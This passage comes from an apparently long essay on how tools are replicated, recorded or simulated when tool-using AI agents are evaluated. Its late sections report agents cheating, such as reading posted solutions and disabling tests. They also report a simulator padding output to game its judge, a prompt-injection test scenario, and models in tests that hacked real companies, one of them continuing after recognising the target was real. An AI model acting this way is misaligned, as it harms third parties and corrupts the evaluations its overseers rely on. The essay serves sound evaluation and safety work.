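| Return the nearest match | Gets the recorded passage, passes | Gets the confirmation for $60, passes |
| Call the live tool | Gets the current passage, passes if the rule still stands | Pays out $240, fails |
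| Have a model write the answer | Gets a plausible passage that may misstate the policy | Depends on whether the model accepts or rejects the amount |

Returning an error gets both verdicts wrong. Returning the nearest match works for the search but hides the overpayment, so an evaluator could reasonably allow near matches for tools that only read and forbid them for tools that write. Making the live call gives the right verdict on B but costs $180.

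Recordings also favour agents that behave like the one that made them. The model that produced a recording will probably phrase its searches similarly next time, so most of them will match recorded calls. A different model will get more errors or approximate responses, which the evaluator may mistake for a difference in skill. Reporting the share of unmatched calls for each model would show how serious this problem is.

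### Working replicas

A replica executes the call, so it still works when the agent phrases a request differently or looks at the booking again. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) provides a replica of a phone assistant's functions. It has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools in 11 domains, including contacts, messages and reminders. The tools are Python functions that share a record of the phone's state, and 44% of them read, change or depend on that state.

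In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off, so `send_message` returns a connection error. The agent has to infer the cause, turn the service on and try again. If the phone is also in low-battery mode, the agent can't turn the service on until it switches that mode off. A stub could return the first error, but the evaluator would have to script responses for every order in which an agent might try the fixes.

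Lu and colleagues score a run against milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The milestones for the text message mix both of Fowler's kinds of verification. The agent must look up the contact with the right arguments (behaviour), and the message database must end up containing the right text and number (state). A milestone can require others to come first, but the agent may otherwise take any route. The program finds the best match between the run and the milestones, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and then computes

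$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0).$$

$M+$ stands for the milestones and $M-$ for the minefields. The last factor is 1 if the agent avoided every minefield and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden event makes the whole score 0.

The simulated phone in ToolSandbox has a connection that is either on or off, and the agent can always repair it by changing settings. Real phones can also lose their signal halfway through a message. Some of ToolSandbox's tools, such as the stock search, call outside web services, so their answers can change between evaluations even though the rest of the simulated phone stays the same.

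*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replica built for security tests. Each task runs in its own temporary Linux container, where the agent can execute real shell commands and change real files. Before the agent starts, a program sets up whatever the task needs, such as emails, web pages or a virtual bank account. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send bank statements to a stranger. The container holds both the credentials file and the bank account, so an agent that obeys can carry out the theft. State persists across the stages of a task, so evaluators can test attacks that plant something early and trigger it later. The environment resets between tasks.

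The shell and the files are real, but the bank and the mail service are replicas, which Li and colleagues call controlled counterparts, with the interface, data formats and basic functions of the originals. Such a replica may omit a fraud check that holds a payment or a card that expired last week. The meaning of "success" in a replica of `refund` also depends on how the replica's author interpreted it.

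Timing is also easy to leave out. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) describes a controlled replay with a local service that applies each write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. The tool calls are fixed and no model takes part. The experiment varies when the grader scores the delayed write and whether runs share the service's state. If `refund` returns at once but writes its record 250 milliseconds later, a grader that reads the database immediately will fail an agent that acted correctly. If the next task starts on the same database, the late write can appear there instead. Because the researchers constructed the schedule, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real benchmarks.

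### UniACE and the effect of the harness

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale how much scores change when evaluators change these choices. Three of them had also written the position paper that argued for holding the harness and environment fixed. The team moved seven benchmarks with 24 domains into one framework and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs, using about 5 billion tokens. Every model used the same harness, with at most 20 steps per agent and a fresh copy of the environment for each task. For web tasks, the framework could use either live search or a snapshot.

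Scores moved a long way in both directions compared with those from the original implementations:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, database | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
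| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama-3.1-70B | 72.1% | 38.4% |

The tools in these rows kept their original functions, so the shifts come mainly from the harness. The original AgentBench harness required models to write their actions as text and often failed to parse them, while UniACE uses structured tool calls. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of interactions in which the model behaved safely was also lower in UniACE than in the original harness. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 31.2% to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 37.3% to 22.9%. This is probably because the new harness successfully executed more of their unsafe actions.

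On the τ-bench retail tasks, the ranking reversed, and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4o by 27 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's wordier outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. If so, the new harness suited GPT-4o badly, and the reversal is weak evidence about which model is the better customer-service agent. A harness can favour some models even when all of them use it. UniACE also limits agents to 20 steps, where the original τ-bench allowed 30 actions, and uses a judge model instead of searching the agent's messages for the required facts. On the airline tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 10.8% to 38.0%, the score an agent that does nothing would get on the original benchmark.

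One web-search question shows how the harness can affect an agent's result even when the tools stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the headmistress of the school that a football coach attended. It had the same search tools on the live web in both harnesses, and it began with the same three queries. In the original harness, it then gave up, using the exact "I do not know" wording that the instructions offered. In UniACE, where an agent can finish only by calling a special answer tool, it kept searching and found the right name in five steps, or eight when the search results came without text excerpts. The harnesses also differed in their prompts, memory and error messages, so the case doesn't establish which difference mattered.

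### Online and offline runs

To examine the tools, Zhu and colleagues ran each of two search benchmarks in the original implementation, in UniACE with live search, and in UniACE with a snapshot.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | UniACE online | UniACE offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
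| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

The original and online runs both use live search but have different harnesses, while the online and offline runs share a harness but differ in what the tools return. GPT-4o-mini's score fell 53.5 points from the original run to the online run, then rose 37.7 points from the online run to the offline run. Someone who compared only the original and offline scores would see a drop of 15.8 points and miss the two larger changes that partly cancelled out.

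The snapshot runs scored higher in all four comparisons, by 7.0 to 37.7 points. Web failures may not explain the whole gap, but the transcripts do contain some. One question asks for the headmaster of a British school. The school's website blocked every request from the live agent, which ran out of steps, while the snapshot contained the page with his name.

But Zhu and colleagues caution that the gap does not isolate the effect of the web's volatility, because the snapshot changes several things at once. For the BFCL questions, they collected the pages that the benchmark lists as its sources, added results from a live search and some irrelevant text, and had a language model summarise the content. The offline agent therefore searched a small collection built around the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 4.3 steps on average in both settings, but its input shrank from 126,900 tokens to 16,900 offline.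 Separating these effects would take further runs, for example with a snapshot of unsummarised pages.

A snapshot can make a task much easier, as another question shows. The agent had to name the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, in the country that produces the most expensive tea. The reference answer is Zhang Yiming. Online, the agent found an excerpt that named Zhong Shanshan and gave that answer, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Offline, it found a 176-character record about Zhang's fortune and answered correctly. But that record lists Zhang second on a wealth ranking, so it doesn't support the answer. The agent may have chosen him mainly because the snapshot contained few other names.

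The matched runs cover four models from 2024 and 2025 on two benchmarks. Stronger agents may cope better with blocked pages and cluttered text, which would narrow the gap.

### Frozen or live

Frozen tools make agents easier to compare, because a change in the tools between two tests can be mistaken for a difference between the agents. Tasks that rely on live services can also become unsolvable over time. According to Zhu and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents for the web-research benchmark BrowseComp and found that a substantial portion of the original tasks had become unsolvable. A frozen test also lets a second team repeat a result and inspect the documents that the agent read.

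However, frozen tools may remove part of the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures in their live cases to the environment or the tools, not the model. That is hard to dispute for the school website, where the agent ran out of steps without giving a name. It is less convincing for another live run of the billionaire question, in which the search results had no excerpts and Forbes repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent named Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate in an article it could open. A good researcher would have told the user that they couldn't access the ranking. Deployed agents often encounter blocked pages, and a test whose snapshot always contains the right page can't show whether an agent would admit it is stuck or guess.

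Supporters of live testing want the agent to face the real tool's delays, errors and clutter because they want the score to predict deployment. But a live test samples only the conditions of one day and one setup. The school's website may have blocked the evaluators' download program but not an ordinary browser, so a company with a different search provider might never meet that problem. Nobody can repeat the test on last month's web to find out. Running two agents on the same tasks in the same hour makes the comparison fairer, but that hour's conditions may still be unusual. Some live tools are also too dangerous to give to an untested agent, depending on what the tools can reach.

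The two methods serve different purposes, so an evaluator who can use both should. Meszaros gives similar advice for ordinary software, recommending that at least one test run without any double. The airline could compare candidate agents on a replica of its booking and payment systems, with the real retriever searching a snapshot of the policy documents. It could then run the best agent through 50 conversations on the real systems, using test bookings. Fifty conversations are too few to rank two similar agents. But if the real payment service returns a reply in 5% of conversations that the replica never produces, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The airline can then add that reply to the replica and run the comparison again.

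## Tools simulated by a language model

A language model can stand in for a tool during an evaluation. The evaluator gives the model the tool's documentation, and the model writes a reply to each call the agent makes. This takes much less work than building a working replica of, for example, an airline's booking system, because someone would have to program every rule the agent might run into. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used GPT-4 this way to look for harmful behaviour by agents without exposing a real mailbox or bank account.

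Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) simulated tools in *StableToolBench* because real ones kept failing. They started from ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of online APIs, and found that only 44.4% of their test calls still succeeded. Their server first looks for a recorded response. If it has none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls.

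The server then stores the reply, so a later agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. Without this step, a simulated tool could give different answers to the same call, and a reliability measure such as pass^k would mix the tool's variation with the agent's. But storing replies also preserves mistakes, so if the model invents a fare rule, every later agent that sends the same query will get it.

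### How the simulator answers a call

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the simulation into two stages. Suppose the agent calls `refund` for $60 on booking K7Q2XD. The simulator has the tool's documentation and "metadata" describing the current state, which here includes the $240 fare.

1. **Parameter validation.** An ordinary program checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. A language model then checks conditions that take more interpretation, such as whether the booking exists and whether the customer paid at least $60. If a check fails, the simulator returns an error message for the first problem it finds.
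2. **Response generation.** If the metadata bears on the call, the model works out the reply from it. Otherwise, it makes up a realistic reply in the documented format.

A model simulating a tool can harmlessly invent a missing confirmation number, but inventing a result for `search_policy` is a serious problem. If the metadata contains no passage about fare differences, the model writes one, and that invented passage determines whether the customer should get her $60.

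Simulators differ in what they give the language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, supplies the tool definitions, the initial state and the full history of calls and replies. The model has to work out the current state from these, so it may build on an error in an earlier simulated reply.

Castellani and colleagues checked 698 simulated replies and found 97% of them correct, but most of the calls were easy. In 498 cases the metadata already contained the expected answer, and the simulator got 98% of those right. The other 200 were malformed calls, calls that broke one of the tool's rules, and valid calls that needed a new answer. People checked the replies to those by hand and found 94% correct.

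A second test used 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. The simulator matched the program's result on 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, for example whether the tool verifies the user's identity before or after it checks the arguments.

Castellani and colleagues also discarded tools that the model couldn't simulate reliably, about 14% of the 85,447 they generated. That is sensible for building a large collection of practice tools, but an airline testing its refund agent has to include `refund` even if it is hard to simulate.

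### Four kinds of fidelity

"The simulator is accurate" can mean at least four things:

- **Format:** the reply has the fields, types and error codes of the real tool.
- **Plausibility:** the reply could have come from the real tool.
- **Consistency with state:** the reply agrees with the records and with what earlier calls did to them.
- **Agreement of verdict:** the agent passes and fails the same tasks as it would with the real tool, and several agents finish in the same order.

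A simulated tool's response can be perfectly formatted and plausible on its own but inconsistent with the agent's earlier actions, and evaluators mostly care about that consistency. For example, a simulated `read_reservation` might still show Monday's flight after the agent has changed the booking. This can cause a careful agent to fail, just as a recorded response can.

Simulator errors can also help a bad agent, such as one that tries to refund the full $240. A simulated `refund` might reject the call because the amount exceeds the fare difference, a reasonable rule that the real tool doesn't have. The agent then corrects the amount and passes.

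Equal average scores don't show that simulated tools give the same results as real ones. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with each set of tools, the verdicts could still differ on as many as 40 tasks, 20 in each direction. The simulator can also give wrong replies that don't change any verdict, such as an invented seat number that nobody asks about. The only direct test is to run the same agents on the same tasks with both sets of tools and compare the results task by task.

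Guo and colleagues report that their simulated APIs are about as realistic and diverse as the real ones. This is evidence that the simulations are plausible, but showing that they are accurate would be difficult because the benchmark exists to replace real APIs that no longer work.

### What the documentation leaves out

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated replies with those of a real service. They took 14 tools from Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar platform, and collected 50 real interactions, half successful and half failed. For each one, they reconstructed the state of the account just before the call, so that a simulator wouldn't fail merely because a user or calendar was missing.

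A simulator based only on the documentation agreed with Lark on whether the call succeeded in 29 of the 50 cases (58%), compared with about half for guessing. The simulator rejected 13 of the 25 calls that Lark had accepted, often because of restrictions that did not exist, and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had rejected.

The replies from Wang and colleagues' own method agreed with the real tool's in 47 of 50 cases, or 94%. People wrote valid calls, a language model turned these into various kinds of invalid ones, and the researchers ran both on the live service. A model then used the responses to write a Python program that imitates the tool. This program answers the calls during the evaluation, so it is closer to a working replica written by a model than to a tool simulated by one. The comparison is therefore good evidence that documentation is a weak basis for imitating a tool, but it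 doesn't show that a model answering live would do as well with the same examples. With only 50 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The researchers also compared replies, not the verdicts that agents would receive.

For the airline, a `refund` simulated from its manual might turn down valid refunds about half the time. A competent agent would look hopeless.

### Right reply, wrong records

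A model simulating a tool that changes records must both write the tool's reply and update the state. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) scored these tasks separately. They collected 400 calls from 167 small programmed environments, such as a fund management system and a login service. They gave each of seven models the tool's source code, the full state before the call and the call, and asked it to predict the reply and list every change to the state. They ran the real code to get the correct answers.

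These are unusually good conditions for a simulator, which is normally given neither the code nor an exact state. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Values the call changes | Calls | Reply correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

Across all calls that changed something, the models got the new state right 10% to 23% of the time. Letting them reason before answering raised the range only slightly, to 19%–25%. Scores recovered slightly for the largest updates because many of them repeat one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

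The gap between the last two columns is a problem for anyone who judges a simulator by reading its replies. On calls that changed five values, GLM-5 wrote the correct reply 90% of the time and got the state right 2% of the time. So in at least 88% of those cases, a correct reply came with wrong records. (The lowest reply scores mean less, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned the right message without the structure around it, and the test required an exact match.)

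The test may be too strict, because some updates include a timestamp or a generated ID that no simulator could predict. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the state failures on calls with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of those 250 calls right. Counting every failure that involves an unpredictable value as correct would raise that to about 105, or 42%, which is still poor for a stand-in database. Later calls would never read many of the wrong values in a simulated database, but those values could still cause a grader that compares databases, as τ-bench's does, to fail an agent that did everything right.

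Some of the errors are obvious. One call submitted three wildlife observations with valid coordinates, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all wrongly rejected it for having invalid latitudes, including 38.75. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that a task was already complete although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress.

These results are compatible with the 94% to 98% that Castellani and colleagues reported, since they graded only the reply, not the updated records. An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by storing the state in a real database and using the model only to write text, but for `refund` and `change_reservation` this means building much of a replica.

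### Facts the model has to supply

The Qwen Team tested how well a simulator predicts an environment's next output from the history. Its benchmark has 2,170 samples from real agent runs in seven kinds of environment, including command shells, web search and phone apps. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and scores it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

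The best simulator, which the team had trained on more than 10 million real interactions, scored 58.71 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 without that training. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct replies. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.82, since a model has no access to the current contents of a changing web page.

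The grading rules are more lenient than those of Liu and colleagues. The output of a calculation has to match exactly, but a timestamp only has to look valid. Content that existed before the run, such as a file the agent didn't create, generally only has to be plausible. This is a fair way to grade a simulator that has no access to the file's contents, but it is less useful to an airline. If the initial state doesn't include the fare on K7Q2XD, a simulated fare of $310 is as plausible as the actual fare of $240, and an agent that relies on it will refund $130 instead of $60.

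### Ten calls in a row

All of these figures are for single calls, while an agent's verdict depends on a whole run. Suppose a simulator answers 95% of calls correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that a ten-call run contains no simulator error is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If a simulator answers 95% of calls correctly and its errors are independent, about 40% of ten-call runs will contain at least one wrong reply. The share of runs with no wrong replies could be as high as 95% if the errors cluster in a few runs, or as low as 50% if they are spread as evenly as possible. With independent errors, the simulator would have to be right on about 99.5% of calls to keep 95% of ten-call runs free of wrong replies. Not every wrong reply changes the verdict, so the 40% is the share of runs whose verdict could be wrong because of the simulator.

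The risk also depends on how many calls an agent makes. An agent that finishes in five calls has a clean run 77% of the time, but a careful agent that makes ten calls because it rereads each record after changing it has one only 60% of the time. If simulator errors usually hurt the agent, the careful one loses more from them. Its extra calls also come right after a change of state, when simulators seem to be weakest. A comparison on simulated tools can therefore favour agents that don't check their work, even though the airline wants agents that do.

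### When exact answers don't matter

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* that the accuracy of a simulated tool's output matters less than whether the agent uses the tool correctly. For example, if a simulated weather tool reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle, the real weather may be different, but the agent can still learn to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, read the reply correctly and answer accordingly.

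Their results give this some support. They trained small agents in a setting where one model with 8 billion parameters set the tasks, simulated both the user and the tools, and graded the outcome. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an outside benchmark, Qwen3-8B-Base's score rose from 0 to 7.88%. That is still low, but well above its scores with the other training methods they tried.

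The Qwen Team trained a search agent entirely on fictional worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so that it couldn't answer from memory and had to search. On WideSearch, a test that requires gathering facts from the real web, the agent's score for individual facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same model trained against a live search engine reached 45.6.

But these results are about training. A later test on an outside benchmark can reveal errors that an agent learned from a simulator, but when the simulator is itself the test, its errors directly affect the reported score. The reasoning still applies to narrow claims, such as that an agent chooses the right tool and fills in its arguments correctly, which an evaluator can test with invented weather data.

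Simulating tools with a language model fails when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when an agent rereads a booking it has just changed. It also fails when the task requires a correct answer, because an agent that uses its tools correctly still cannot work out the right refund from an invented fare or policy.

Rare errors are harder to spot because they don't appear in the simulation. If the real payment service sometimes returns a code that isn't in its manual, a simulator working from the manual will probably never produce it. The agent's score then won't reflect how the agent would react to that code.

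Even in training, the simulator seems to need some facts to work from. The Qwen Team trained a tool-using agent with an uninstructed simulator, and the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator received instructions about the hidden state and how to respond at each turn, the score rose to 36.1. The team attributes the drop to a lack of grounding. That's plausible, but the instructions also added deliberate difficulties such as partial failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better information.

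### One model in every role

An evaluation becomes circular when the same model, or closely related ones, simulates the tools, acts as the agent and judges the result. Suppose a model tends to assume that every airline refunds fare differences. When it simulates the `search_policy` tool, it writes a passage that permits the refund. As the agent, it then refunds $60, and as the judge, it approves the refund. The agent gets a perfect score even if the airline's actual policy forbids the refund.

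StableToolBench comes close to this arrangement. GPT-4 Turbo simulated the tools' replies, helped choose which tasks were solvable and graded the answers, and a preview version of it was one of the agents. With the same search strategy, that agent solved 60.6% of tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 63.0%. But the GPT-4 Turbo agent won 70.2% of comparisons against a common baseline, while GPT-3.5 won 64.7%. In these comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo often had to choose between two answers that had both succeeded or both failed. These numbers are not enough to tell whether its agent's answers were better or the judge preferred their style.

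A simulator can learn to exploit the judge that scores its output. During training, the Qwen Team's model added lines such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to simulated output, which raised its score without making the output more accurate. The team then used programs to check part of the output and gave no credit for such lines where the content had to match exactly.

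Using a judge from another company helps less than one might hope, because it can share the simulator's assumptions about how software usually works. In the latitude example, models from three companies invented the same kind of error. In another case from Liu and colleagues, models from four companies gave a piece of returned equipment the same wrong status, which was plausible but appeared nowhere in the code.

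Checks that don't depend on a model's assessment, such as running real code or comparing replies with recorded ones, avoid this circularity. Tang and colleagues used one model for every role during training but measured success on benchmarks built by others. The airline could similarly have a clerk compare a sample of simulated policy passages with the actual rules.

### Simulated customers

The customer in a test is usually a language model too, and the same questions apply. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who received the scripts for 165 airline and retail tasks and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated customers.

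The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Its success rate was lower than with people when the simulator was one of four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the scripts, not to greater realism.

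The simulated customers were easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give more details upfront and complain less when something went wrong. An agent may look better than it is if it never has to ask for details such as a booking code. Part of the gap in the agent's results could also come from participants misreading their scripts, which would make the agent fail even when it acted correctly.

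The researchers compared simulators using an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial on 50 tasks, prompting a simulator to behave more like the participants made some habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

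The participants' verdicts often differed from the benchmark's. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and they thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it scored as successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as a weakness of the automatic score, and it partly is, because a database check can't measure whether a conversation was tiresome. But customers can't always tell whether the agent succeeded. Someone who is told that her $60 is on its way will probably report success, though only the payment record can show whether that is true.

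All the participants talked to the same agent, so the study doesn't show whether simulated customers rank different agents correctly. They might make every agent look about 10 points better, which would leave the ranking intact, or they might mostly help agents that are bad at asking questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulators first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

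### Whether the agent can tell

An agent might also recognise that a tool's output is simulated and behave differently. It could be more careful because it infers that someone is testing it, or less careful because no real money is at stake. Either way, its score would no longer be a good guide to how it behaves with the airline's customers.

The Qwen Team ran a related test in which judge models saw the history of a run and two possible outputs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. An agent in an evaluation has a harder task because it has no second output for comparison, but it does see many outputs in a row. If the tool rejects a valid latitude, or a booking reverts to Monday after being changed, that is a clue that the tool is simulated, though real software has bugs too.

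Agents can also adapt to a simulator without recognising that it is one. In the Qwen Team's search experiment, the simulated results deliberately left out details, and the agent trained on them learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent trained on live search learned to open fewer, going from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information.

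An evaluator could use recorded calls to check whether the agent recognises simulated replies. The harness would replay a conversation up to some point, then show the agent either the tool's real reply or a simulated one and record what the agent does next. The two replies should contain the same facts, since otherwise the agent may act differently only because it has different information. If the agent rereads the booking before a refund in 60% of cases after a real reply but in 80% after a simulated one, something in the style of the simulated reply is affecting its behaviour. The evaluator would then have reason to distrust the score from the simulated tool, even if the agent never mentions a test.

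## What the tools can reach outside the test

A simulated `refund` can write a misleading reply, but it can't pay anyone. Real tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, give a more faithful test and can also do things the evaluator never planned. The reach of a tool is what it can read or change outside the test environment. "The test is isolated" is a claim about reach, and it combines two assumptions:

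- **Answers:** the agent cannot obtain the answers through its tools.
- **Containment:** the agent's actions cannot affect real systems.

Let $R$ be everything the agent can read through any sequence of calls and $W$ everything it can change. Let $K$ be the material that gives away the answers, and $E$ the test environment. The assumptions are then

$$R \cap K = \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \subseteq E.$$

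The answers assumption concerns the validity of the score. Suppose `search_policy` also indexes the folder where the airline's testers keep their goal records. The agent searches for booking K7Q2XD, finds "expected: Tuesday flight, $60 refund", and does that. Nobody is harmed, but the pass is no evidence that the agent can apply the refund policy.

The containment assumption concerns the safety of the test. Suppose the index is clean, but `refund` still has the key to the live payment service. The agent calculates the $60 refund correctly and passes, but the airline has paid a real $60 to whoever owns the card in the test record.

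### Answers within reach

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an account of agents using their tools to cheat. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it. According to CAISI's *Background* page, what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, because a score misleads its readers whether or not the model "knew" it was taking a shortcut.

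CAISI searched its old logs with language models as reviewers, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the vulnerability the task named | 4.8% |

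Only the top two rows concern what the agent could reach outside the test; the other two are exploits of the grader. All four figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which competitors find a secret string called a flag. Many competitors later posted their solutions online. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 using a posted solution to solve a challenge, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models it checked. These cases were rare overall, but if GPT-5 attempted each challenge once, its three would add 7.5 percentage points to its score. CAISI ran varying numbers of attempts, so the effect could be smaller, but it would still favour a model that looked up the answers over one that tried to solve the challenges.

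SWE-bench asks agents to fix old bugs in open-source software, and CAISI left the internet on so that they could install the packages they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used the connection to read how someone had already fixed the bug. Turning the internet off would not remove every leak. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file inside the environment, so $K$ can overlap with $E$.

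CAISI found no clear preferred setting for internet access in SWE-bench Verified's documentation, but learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running the benchmark offline. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published by CAISI, therefore asks benchmark developers to standardise what agents may and may not use, and to publish both the access a model should have and the rules for its prompt. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In its cyber tests, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved domains.

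The rules also have to match what the evaluator will enforce. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target's source code. A model that followed the ban literally was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. The new prompt allows downloading the source code but forbids looking up detailed analyses and exploits.

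### Tests that only seemed isolated

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag challenges in an environment that belonged to Irregular, an outside testing company. In contract terms, Anthropic assumed that the environment had no internet connection, but nobody guaranteed it. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with its partner.

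The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six that had affected the three organisations. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the time of the disclosure had noticed nothing. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that Anthropic had given no indication in its response that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

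The false assumption also affected the agents' behaviour. A model told in its prompt that it has "no internet access" has reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that a target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real and convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had compromised a real system. Anthropic warns that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison, but they still show that an evaluator can't count on the agent to notice when isolation has failed.

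Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check vendors more strictly. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it has since resumed testing with additional controls, including a real-time classifier.

Other developers had also used Irregular's environment. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, describes a second error that compounded the open connection. Irregular's engineers had invented a company as the target, but its name matched a real domain. They normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the domain was obscure.

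Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Meta's partner Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about its own containment and anomaly detection. Those questions seem fair, because a developer that relies on a partner's isolation is itself assuming that the isolation works.

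Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had accessed protected systems at three companies in May and had treated them as authorised targets, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google learned of this from Irregular at the end of July. It saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because the model had stopped, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, also said in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* that "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." But it stopped only after it had got into real systems, so containment had already failed. Google says it has worked with its testing partner to change the procedures.

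Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and to recheck invented names before every run because people register new domains all the time. It also maintains that the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Developers who use the same tester also inherit its mistakes, so if several of them report that a test was isolated, their reports aren't independent evidence that it was.

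### The AISI runs

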